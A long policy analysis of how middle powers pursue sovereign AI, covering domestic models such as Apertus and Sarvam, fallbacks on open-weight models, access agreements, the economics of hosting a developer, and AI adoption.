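Europe has built joint alternatives to American technology before. Galileo, its satellite navigation system, gives Europeans a service that Washington can't switch off. EU ministers approved it in 2002 and planned to have it working in 2008. Private companies were supposed to pay for two-thirds of the satellite deployment, but the partnership collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the cost. By the time the first services started in December 2016, the programme had cost more than €10 billion, about three times the early estimates.

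The gigafactory plan also expects private investors to provide two-thirds of the money, so Galileo's history is a reason to be cautious about the plan's budget. More encouragingly, Galileo survived American pressure. In 2001 the Pentagon urged European defence ministers to reconsider the project, partly because its signals could interfere with military GPS. The Europeans continued, and the two sides settled the dispute over signals in 2004.

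Airbus is a closer match because it had to sell a product. France and West Germany founded it in 1970, after the British government pulled out of the project. Its first aircraft sold poorly for years, and government loans kept the company going. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. The United States challenged the loans at the World Trade Organization and in 2019 won the right to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

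Airbus also suffered from divided management. For three decades it was a partnership of national companies, each with its own factories and interests. Even after the companies merged, engineers in Germany and France used incompatible versions of design software for the A380. As a result, the wiring did not fit, and the aircraft was about two years late.

Airbus managed to compete while relying on American suppliers. In 1972 the US government refused to let General Electric share an engine core with the French company Snecma. It relented a year later, after talks between presidents Nixon and Pompidou, and the resulting engine later powered the Airbus A320. The precedent suggests that negotiation can resolve a dispute over a critical component, though a year's delay would do more harm in AI.

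The pace of AI is the main reason to doubt that a joint developer could repeat the success of Galileo or Airbus. Galileo was eight years late but still useful, because phones use satellite signals in much the same way as they did in 2008. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so Airbus had time to learn from its early aircraft and win customers. A language model loses much of its value within a year, and an eight-year delay would make it worthless. A joint developer would also have to pay for a more expensive model before knowing whether the last one had attracted enough customers.

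## Countries that settle for smaller models and secured access

Most governments outside the United States and China want enough AI under their own control to keep ministries, hospitals and banks working if a foreign supplier stops serving them. They are not trying to reach the frontier, alone or with partners. Some pay for smaller domestic models, while others run foreign open-weight models on their own machines or negotiate access to American models.

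CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. The total reflects interest better than capability, because it gives a small dataset the same weight as a national supercomputer. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project, and some projects are not yet running.

About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, and CNAS judges all of these models to be far behind the frontier. Around two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Most of the other projects that disclose their methods fine-tune a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, most commonly Meta's Llama, but Chinese ones have spread to six countries since 2025.

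### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, training data and code. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put the original models' training data at 15 trillion tokens. This implies that training the larger model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the estimate for South Korea's A.X K1 but a tenth of the estimate for GPT-5.

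The budget is small, and the published figures cover the whole Swiss AI Initiative, which also pays for other research. The initiative will receive 20 million Swiss francs (about $25 million) for 2025–2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. It started with more than 10 million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Training the larger Apertus model would have taken about 4.4 million GPU hours at the speed assumed earlier for Britain's Isambard-AI.

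The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, adding images, audio and an optional reasoning mode. The table gives scores from Xu and colleagues for the larger version and three smaller competing models, all with reasoning switched off. OLMo, from an American non-profit institute, is also fully open, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70bn) | OLMo 3.1 (32bn) | Gemma 4 (31bn) | Qwen3.5 (27bn) |
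|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4% | 66.0% | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0% | 79.6% | 96.4% | 89.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8% | 61.4% | 77.8% | 74.3% |

Apertus follows instructions about as well as the others but is much weaker at mathematics and programming. Gemma and Qwen even answer questions about Switzerland better, with less than half as many parameters. Some Apertus users blame the decision to train only on open data, which excludes material that commercial developers use. That is probably part of the reason, but OLMo's training data is also published, and OLMo is still much better at mathematics.

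*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads of Apertus, though the team's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first version but has not used either for client work, mainly because the answers do not follow the source documents closely enough.

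The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is introducing Apertus to translate confidential documents. Its employees are allowed to use online translators such as DeepL, but they sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. The new tool runs in the canton's own data centre, and about 100 employees were due to try it before a wider release, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller version of Apertus, which raised its score in the company's tests from 90% to 94%. Meta's much larger Llama Scout scored 91.4%.

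The result shows that a small model can be good enough for a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence that a country should train its own. Artificialy appears to have tested Llama Scout without fine-tuning it, and Apertus scored slightly lower than Scout before its own fine-tuning. Confidentiality did not require a Swiss model either, since Artificialy's tool previously used an open-weight model from Mistral, which a canton could host just as safely. Ticino switched to Apertus partly because it could check what data the model was trained on and whether the developers had respected copyright.

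The team is training Apertus 2.0, with more emphasis on programming, mathematics and agents. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* (2026) reports that the model should be released in early 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told a conference that Switzerland needs its own AI because access to foreign models is not guaranteed. He does not expect Apertus to compete with frontier models.

### India's subsidy for Sarvam

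India has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country in the index. Its best-known developer, Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026, both trained from scratch. Sarvam's previous model was a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small, and critics had objected that this left India dependent on a foreign developer, according to Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift* (2026).

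The government helps mainly by making chips cheaper. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.1 billion) and gives about 20 start-ups a 40% discount on GPUs. The money goes to the cloud companies that own the chips. The Hans India's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models* reports that Sarvam had received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips and a subsidy of nearly 99 crore rupees (about $11 million) by February. If that was 40% of the bill, the full price was about $27 million. Sarvam's subsidy was almost nine-tenths of all the GPU subsidies the mission had paid out, so it had spent little on the other start-ups.

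In return, the government planned to take a stake of 1–2%, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. This looks like a good deal for taxpayers, but a stake that small would give the state almost no say in the company.

The larger model uses only 9 billion parameters at a time. If it was trained on 16 trillion tokens, as the smaller one was, its training took about 9 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of the estimate for Apertus. It is still competitive with other cheap models. CIOL's *Sarvam Launches Open-Weight AI Models Built For Multilingual India* (2026) reports that in Sarvam's tests it beat DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at completing multi-step tasks but trailed some rivals at programming. In November Sarvam compared an improved version with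 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google's cheapest range. Sarvam charges 25 rupees (about 27 US cents) per million tokens of output.

Sarvam uses the smaller model in a platform for conversational agents and the larger one in its own assistant, Indus. The models support all 22 of India's official languages, which foreign developers have less reason to prioritise. But India still imports most of the few trillion tokens it uses each day, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. Sarvam therefore also runs other developers' open-weight models on Indian machines, using chips it bought without a subsidy.

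### Japan's fallback

Japan pays for selected domestic models and compute but keeps buying from foreign suppliers, an approach that Woodward and Rogoyski call "selective fallback". This approach is still expensive. Japan and the UAE together account for more than two-thirds of the investment disclosed in CNAS's index, most of which is probably for infrastructure.

One of the largest Japanese models, LLM-jp-3 from the National Institute of Informatics, has 172 billion parameters. The institute trained it from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens, which implies about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. When it came out in December 2024, it did better on Japanese tests than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was by then two years old. Japan's Digital Agency uses domestic AI for a narrower task, giving officials a translation tool from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. As in Ticino, a specialised model can handle official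 documents without matching the best general models.

### Running open models at home

A country can gain control more cheaply by running a model that someone else trained. Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of control that they consider realistic for countries without a frontier developer, and give rough order-of-magnitude cost estimates.

| Form of control | What the country pays for | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
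|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Machines at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Data and governance | Control over data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for local languages and important fields | Under $10 million per model | Foreign developers neglecting local needs |
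| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use AI |

The inference estimate is plausible. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt and 2 kilowatts per chip, each chip costs about $76,000, including its share of the data centre. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so one copy requires nearly $5 million of equipment and buildings. A government could host about six copies for $30 million or 40 for $200 million, before paying for electricity and staff. It could serve many more people by giving routine work to smaller models. Sarvam, for example, has adapted its larger model to run on a single GPU.

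Countries that buy the machines also need to test their fallback, because an untested one may fail when it is needed. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and regularly practise switching to an open-weight model run domestically. They also want governments to keep their own copies of the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets others run the model on their own equipment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

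### Where Kimi K3 falls short

A domestic copy of Kimi K3 would cover most office work, but Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in a joint test that it was much weaker at the hardest cyber tasks. The table gives the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
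|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The network had about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. It was easier than a real target because it had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In the browser test, each model had to write an exploit for a known flaw. Neither test measured how well K3 finds new flaws in software or repairs them, which matters more to most defenders. Writing exploits still helps defenders because it shows which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

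K3 also clearly outperformed the previous month's best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. The British institute's own study found that the gap in cyber capabilities between open and closed models had narrowed in 2026 (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

A weaker model can still sort security logs, review code and help staff decide which updates to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most intrusions exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, so a government with little money should fix those before it trains a model.

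### How a fallback could weaken

A stored model keeps working but gets steadily less competitive. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, also from Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed one. If open releases stopped and the frontier kept advancing at the same pace, that lag would reach 15 months after a year. Most good open models come from Chinese companies, which publish them largely to win users and investors. The companies could stop if doing so no longer helped their business or if Beijing refused an export licence.

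Domestic models offer some protection against this, but not much yet. Artificialy's head of language processing estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. On these rough figures, a stored copy of Moonshot's model would take 21 months to fall equally far behind. The stronger reason to continue training Apertus or Sarvam is to retain a team that can build the next model if nobody abroad will supply one.

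The US government could also restrict Chinese open-weight models. Reports in July 2026 that it was considering this drew two protests, one on behalf of 179 start-up founders and companies and another from a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral. The second group argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

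American restrictions could make new models harder to get and run, because American companies own much of the world's cloud capacity and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The United States could also require a country to avoid Chinese models as a condition of getting chips, much as it asked the UAE to cut its AI ties with China.

Most of these strategies depend on foreign chips. Switzerland and India both trained their models on Nvidia hardware. About 70% of the projects in CNAS's index had at least one foreign partner when Woodward and Rogoyski consulted it, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A chip embargo would not stop machines that are already installed, but each new generation of open models may need more machines.

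### Promises of access

An access agreement could, if it held, give a country the best models available, which no fallback can provide. Chatham House advises middle powers to offer frontier developers specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. It also describes a more drastic option, in which a country commits fully to the American or Chinese system in exchange for access, security and lower costs.

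A contract with a developer can provide for notice, refunds and help with moving to another model, but it cannot oblige the developer to break its own country's law. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its models from customers who had done nothing wrong, and customers who used the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same time. A promise from OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore useful against a commercial decision but offers little protection from an American export order.

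Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate with each other instead, as they do over energy and defence supplies. An agreement could require published grounds for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and compensation. The agreement would be stronger than a company's promise because breaking it would damage relations between states. It would still depend on Washington's restraint, since a president could invoke national security. Aligning fully with one superpower makes a smaller country more dependent on that restraint, because it gives up its alternative suppliers and has less leverage if the promise is broken.

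### Assets that other countries need

A country is more likely to keep its access if cutting it off would hurt the other side. The strongest examples are in the chip supply chain, where the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC. Chatham House thinks energy could give middle powers the most leverage, because electricity may become the main limit on AI by 2030. Sweden, Finland and Canada also have cool climates, which reduce the power data centres need.

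The value of such an asset depends on how easily a buyer can replace it. Developers have no good substitute for ASML's most advanced machines, but they can choose among many countries with electricity. If Canada threatened to switch off an American data centre, the owner would build the next one elsewhere. Even withholding ASML's machines would work slowly, since chip factories can keep using the ones they have, and it would hurt the Netherlands' largest technology company. These assets are more useful before a crisis, when a government can make access to models a condition of supplying new machines, sites or power.

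## What hosting a developer costs and returns

Governments have spent their AI budgets on very different things. Some own shares in a developer, some subsidise chips, and others supply land or introductions to customers, so the public costs in the table are only roughly comparable. For example, Canada could sell its Cohere shares, while Switzerland will not get its research money back.

| Host or programme | Main instruments | Public cost | What it controls | Result so far |
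|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permits, contracts, export controls | Small next to private investment of $285.9bn in 2025 | Headquarters, most compute, foreigners' access | Most of the leading developers |
| China | State funds, cheap power, limits on travel and foreign sales | An estimated $184bn for all AI companies, 2000–2023 | Headquarters, key staff, technology exports | Half a dozen serious developers, some months behind |
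| United Kingdom | Start-up fund, public compute | £560m fund, £225m supercomputer | Small stakes in start-ups, law over local staff | Large American-owned laboratories |
| France | Stake in Mistral, military contract, takeover screening | Undisclosed | Mistral's headquarters, a veto over some buyers | Mistral about a year behind in March 2026 |
| Canada | Shares in Cohere, subsidised compute | Up to C$1.84bn for Cohere | Promises on headquarters and jobs, a stake of about 4.5% | Fast-growing company below the frontier |
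| South Korea | Contest, then a frontier programme | $136m at first, $3.5bn more planned | Headquarters of several developers | Remaining teams at 49–59% of the leader's score in August |
| UAE | Sites, power, state-linked investment | Over $30bn for the first gigawatt, shared with companies | Land, power, buildings, minority shares | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| Singapore | Help for companies that open offices | Probably small | Law over local offices | Over 40 AI companies opened or announced offices in 2026 |
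| European Union | Shared data centres | €1bn firm, €4bn conditional | Computing time | No gigafactory site chosen |
| Switzerland | Public research model | $25m for 2025–2028 | Weights, data, code, research team | Fully open model far behind the frontier |
| India | Chip subsidies | $1.1bn programme, $11m of it to Sarvam by February | Planned 1–2% of Sarvam | Models that compete with cheap foreign ones |

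No middle power in the table has gained a frontier developer. Whether they should keep trying depends on what hosting one would bring. Supporters mostly expect profits and tax revenue, skilled jobs and spin-off companies, assured access to models, and bargaining power.

### Profits and tax

A developer's profits go to its owners, who can live anywhere. Alphabet's shareholders gained from DeepMind in London, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has gained from Anthropic in the United States. A government that mainly wants a share of AI profits could therefore buy shares in several listed developers through a public pension fund. This would spread its risk and let it sell at any time.

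Tax revenue is more divided between countries. Income tax mostly goes to the country where the staff are, while corporate tax goes to the country where the company books its profits. This is often where it has its headquarters, but it can be a low-tax country where it holds its patents. Developers also have large costs to deduct. At recent rates, compute and infrastructure alone cost Anthropic about three-fifths of its revenue.

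The OECD expects countries with weaker AI industries to gain productivity from foreign models but to capture only a limited share of the rents (profits above the normal return). How much they lose depends on competition. If rivals keep catching up and prices keep falling, most of the benefit goes to users and developers earn few rents. Hosting a developer becomes much more valuable if two or three companies pull far ahead.

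In the middle powers, AI developers' revenue is still small relative to the national economy. Cohere's annual recurring revenue was at most about US$640 million in September 2026, in a Canadian economy of roughly $2.3 trillion. If wider use of AI raised Canada's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the economy would be about 1%, or $23 billion, larger after ten years, a gain 36 times Cohere's revenue. Cohere's revenue would exceed that gain if the company grew as large as Anthropic, whose revenue of $65 billion equals almost 3% of Canadian output.

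### Jobs and spin-off companies

Skilled jobs and most spin-off companies are located where a developer's staff work. Foreign ownership has not prevented either. The founders of Mistral and Ineffable Intelligence had worked for foreign-owned labs in the countries where they started their companies. The risk is that a foreign owner could move the most interesting work elsewhere, leaving local staff to learn less that would help them start their own companies.

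Canada will pay up to C$1.6 million for each of the 1,000 jobs that Cohere has promised. The net cost is lower because the government gets shares in return, but the benefit is also smaller than 1,000 new jobs, since many of the people Cohere hires would have found other good jobs. Britain, by comparison, got Anthropic's 800-person office without any announced subsidy.

Data centres bring a lot of construction work but need few people once they are running. An office's value depends on whether its staff do research or, as in Singapore, mostly sales.

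### Access to models

Jurisdiction over a developer's headquarters gives a government power over access but does not guarantee access for its citizens. Americans too lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the June 2026 licensing order, although American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

Owning shares in a developer or hosting its staff gave even less protection, since neither MGX's shares nor Anthropic's London office exempted anyone from the order. Hosting a data centre does not let a country make the developer run a particular model there. The surest protection is still a copy of the weights on a machine the user controls, which does not require a domestic developer.

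A domestic model would also leave many other dependencies in place, including email and banking, which a language model cannot replace. Martin (2026), in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, recalls that American sanctions on the International Criminal Court in 2025 cut officials off from their email accounts and froze their bank accounts.

### Bargaining power

Henry Farrell, who co-developed the theory of weaponised interdependence, told Martin that smaller powers should find alternative suppliers where they can and look for "counter leverage". A domestic developer can be an alternative supplier, but it gives its host leverage only if other countries need its models. Few customers in the United States or China would struggle without Mistral or Cohere.

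Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute says Britain should build critical technologies that others depend on. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes advanced chipmaking machines. Yet such leverage can be hard to use. The Netherlands also hosts the International Criminal Court, and the Dutch position in the chip industry did not stop US sanctions on court officials. Threatening to withhold the machines would have damaged a close alliance with the United States.

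Data centres can weaken a host's bargaining position, because their owners need a steady supply of new chips, as US conditions on the UAE showed. Small shareholdings do little to strengthen it. Bargaining power comes mostly from jurisdiction over something that others cannot quickly replace. A developer's headquarters gives the host this power only if the developer is at or near the frontier.

### The argument for using AI widely

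A country may gain more by using AI well than by hosting a developer. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. His core argument, in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, is that a technology has an effect only once people adopt it, and a general-purpose technology has potential adopters in nearly every part of the economy.

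Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain benefited less from leading in cotton than from having mechanics who could use iron machinery in many trades. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, which it could do because it had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because Americans adopted computers more widely.

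According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, the argument applied to AI favours training many competent engineers over trying to monopolise the best models. However, the argument rests on only three cases, all concerning great powers over several decades. The cases also do not fully separate invention from use, because the United States led in both inventing and using computers.

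Europe's experience with computers shows the difference between the two more clearly. Information technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, but much less in Europe, according to research cited in *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026). European companies could buy the same computers but were slower to use them across the economy, especially in services such as retail.

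### Where the income gains fall

Filippucci and colleagues, from the OECD and Harvard, estimate how much AI could add to incomes over the next decade. They start with the productivity of each industry:

productivity gain = gain on an exposed task × share of tasks exposed × rise in the share of firms using AI

Experiments with customer service, programming and similar work suggest that AI raises productivity by about 30% on tasks it can help with. If AI could help with half of an industry's tasks and the share of firms using it rose by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity would rise by 6%. This figure doesn't depend on where a developer trained the model.

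The researchers then put these gains into a model of world trade. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country, or between 1% and 10% over ten years. The United States is near the top, but so are Switzerland, Britain and the Netherlands, which have large knowledge-intensive industries such as finance. South Korea and Ireland also do well because their businesses are well placed to adopt AI.

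Countries can also gain from AI used abroad, through cheaper imports. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members. But a country that did not adopt AI while everyone else did would gain little, because its exporters would face competitors with lower prices.

These estimates only partly support Ding's argument, because the model leaves out the profits and costs of developing AI and assumes that competition passes the benefits on to users. It shows that customers can gain a great deal, but not how much more a host could earn.

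### Adoption without a developer

Many countries that host no frontier developer already use AI more widely than the United States. The table gives Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026.

| Economy | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| Norway | 49.4% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
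| Hungary | 33.3% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| World | 18.8% |

The United States ranked 21st in AI adoption, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Low use in rural areas is part of the reason, but even metropolitan counties averaged only 32.9% adoption in Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. China's position is less certain because Microsoft's estimates, which are based on anonymised usage data, do not yet cover all new AI services, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. Microsoft plans to include more of them, which should raise China's figure in particular.

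A count of users does not measure economic benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who uses it all day, which helps explain how the United States can rank 21st for users but near the top for expected income gains. Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) reports that Microsoft gives a similar warning. In Microsoft's survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, AI's perceived effect was more than twice as strongly linked to company culture, management support and similar factors as to workers' own attitudes. Training is one obvious gap. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports that only 40% of Irish workers said they had received enough.

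Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain's returns from AI will depend less on which models it can get than on energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories. This is plausible for most businesses. A drug company that uses AI to propose a thousand new compounds still needs laboratories to test them.

### When owners withhold or overprice the best models

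The case for adoption depends on foreign companies continuing to sell good models at reasonable prices. A company that uses a model over the internet can lose access in an afternoon, whereas a factory that bought an American machine tool in 1900 could keep using it whatever the US government decided. The OECD warns that dependent countries are more exposed to high prices, service disruptions, selective access and export controls. It cites the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos models as an example of how early access can favour large established companies.

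By a rough estimate, a country that always received each AI improvement three months late would have an income about 0.24% lower than with immediate access. A one-year delay would lower it by about 1%. These figures assume that AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the country's annual income growth, the top of Filippucci and colleagues' range. For an economy the size of Canada's, the losses would be roughly $5.5 billion and $22 billion a year.

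Such losses would justify a large investment in a developer that could prevent them. But Chinese open-weight models already limit the delay to about three months, so a domestic developer would reduce the loss only if it shortened the delay further. Neither Mistral nor Cohere has done so, and their main economic value is as insurance in case the Chinese releases stop.

Open-weight models also limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for ordinary work. However, the OECD notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a company's total bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

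This reasoning depends on AI improving incomes gradually. It is weaker for cyber defence, where a few months can matter, and it would not apply if the leading systems gave their owners a decisive military advantage, as Leicht fears.

### Foreign buyers and the supply of capital

Blocking a foreign takeover keeps a company's headquarters at home but removes a source of money. China had domestic investors able to buy Manus back, but Britain had no obvious replacement for Google's money when DeepMind was for sale. A government that blocks a takeover without a replacement investor has to provide the money itself or risk keeping a developer that cannot afford its next model.

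A shortage of domestic customers makes the problem worse. Dan Howl of BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, told Martin that the British market is too small for its best start-ups to grow as their owners would like, and that the British technology industry has a culture of selling companies. Howl suggests better access to the European market, which, unlike a ban, would address the reason for selling.

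Mistral and Cohere have taken a middle course by selling minority stakes to many foreign investors. This raises money without giving any one buyer control, but it dilutes the existing owners. If Mistral issued new shares equal to 14% of the company in each future round, as it did in its latest one, and current shareholders bought none, they would own less than half after five rounds. France screens only single large buyers, so foreigners could eventually own most of Mistral without any needing approval.

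### Champions and competition

A government that favours one champion can give it all the available chips and contracts. Splitting these between several companies slows each company down, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose three equal teams share a budget, so each has a third of the compute, and all budgets grow 3.5-fold a year. By the earlier formula for catching up on a smaller budget, each team would be about four months behind a single champion on Epoch AI's best guess about algorithmic progress, or six months on the 2024 estimate.

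Choosing the wrong company could easily cost more, as LG's fall from first to last on benchmarks in South Korea's contest suggests.

A champion also gives its government a conflict of interest, as Canada has through its stake in Cohere. The OECD warns that conflicts of interest and lobbying distort competition in AI, especially when a dominant company can influence the rules.

Governments can keep some of the benefits of scale by letting companies take turns using all of a large public cluster. They can also let foreign and domestic companies compete for public contracts on the same tests. Neither approach guarantees that the winner will stay in the country, which is what many supporters of a national champion want most.

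### Whether regulation decides where developers go

Light regulation is not enough to attract a frontier developer, since many middle powers have it and no developer. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires a developer to evaluate its models. By contrast, California has passed a law on frontier models and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has several developers despite strict controls on their staff and foreign investors.

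However, this is weak evidence that regulation has no effect. Schwab and colleagues chose places without a frontier developer, and the Californian companies were there long before Senate Bill 53. A better test would compare places with similar capital, researchers and electricity but different rules, though such places are hard to find.

The effect of a rule also depends on the activity it covers. Mistral, for example, could not avoid the EU's AI Act by moving to San Francisco if it still served French customers. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of the cost of complying. One is that developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies will adopt them worldwide. Under either view, a developer would save little by moving its headquarters.

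A rule on training is easier to avoid, because a developer can train in one country and sell in another. Uncertainty over copyright was one reason OpenAI withdrew from its English data centre project, but the company still expanded its British workforce. Rules on capital can have a larger effect. American limits on investment in Chinese AI gave Manus a reason to move from Beijing to Singapore.

For data centres, speed seems to matter more than tax or electricity prices. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the costs, revenues, taxes and timetables of data centres and found that the time needed to get power mattered most. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, so if the equipment stood idle for a year, interest at 5.75% would come to about $2.2 billion. Cutting the electricity price by five US cents per kilowatt-hour would save only about $440 million a year at full load.

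The Carnegie finding does not apply to headquarters, for which capital and experienced staff matter more. Regulation could still determine the choice between two otherwise equally good places, but few middle powers are close enough to the United States in capital and staff for it to be decisive.

### The opportunity cost for poorer countries

Public money spent on a developer or data centre cannot go to schools, clinics or power lines, which matters most where public debt is already high. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, warns that governments often measure the full budget cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Tax breaks are particularly easy to underestimate because the lost revenue does not appear as spending.

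The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. It warns that countries may undercut one another with such offers, leaving the public with much of the risk while companies keep much of the return. If the Carnegie model is right, some of these tax breaks will go to companies that would have chosen the same country anyway, because it could connect them to the grid quickly.

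Even $100 million, a large sum for many poor countries, would not bring a developer near the frontier. It would buy enough equipment to run about 20 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, or pay to adapt at least ten smaller models to local languages and needs. The World Bank says that developing countries do not need to build huge general-purpose models, but that importing AI tools without adapting them is not enough.

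Wider use of AI is not an easy alternative, though. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, expect poorer countries to gain less from AI because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services, where most of the gains occur. Many also have gaps in power, internet connections, skills and institutions, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

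The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) advises governments to decide layer by layer, from energy and chips to models and applications, whether to build their own or rely on partners. It does not show that countries that did so got better results, but the advice suits a tight budget. A country with frequent power cuts should probably invest in electricity first. A better grid would help factories and hospitals even if AI proved less useful than expected, whereas AI chips would be out of date within a few years.
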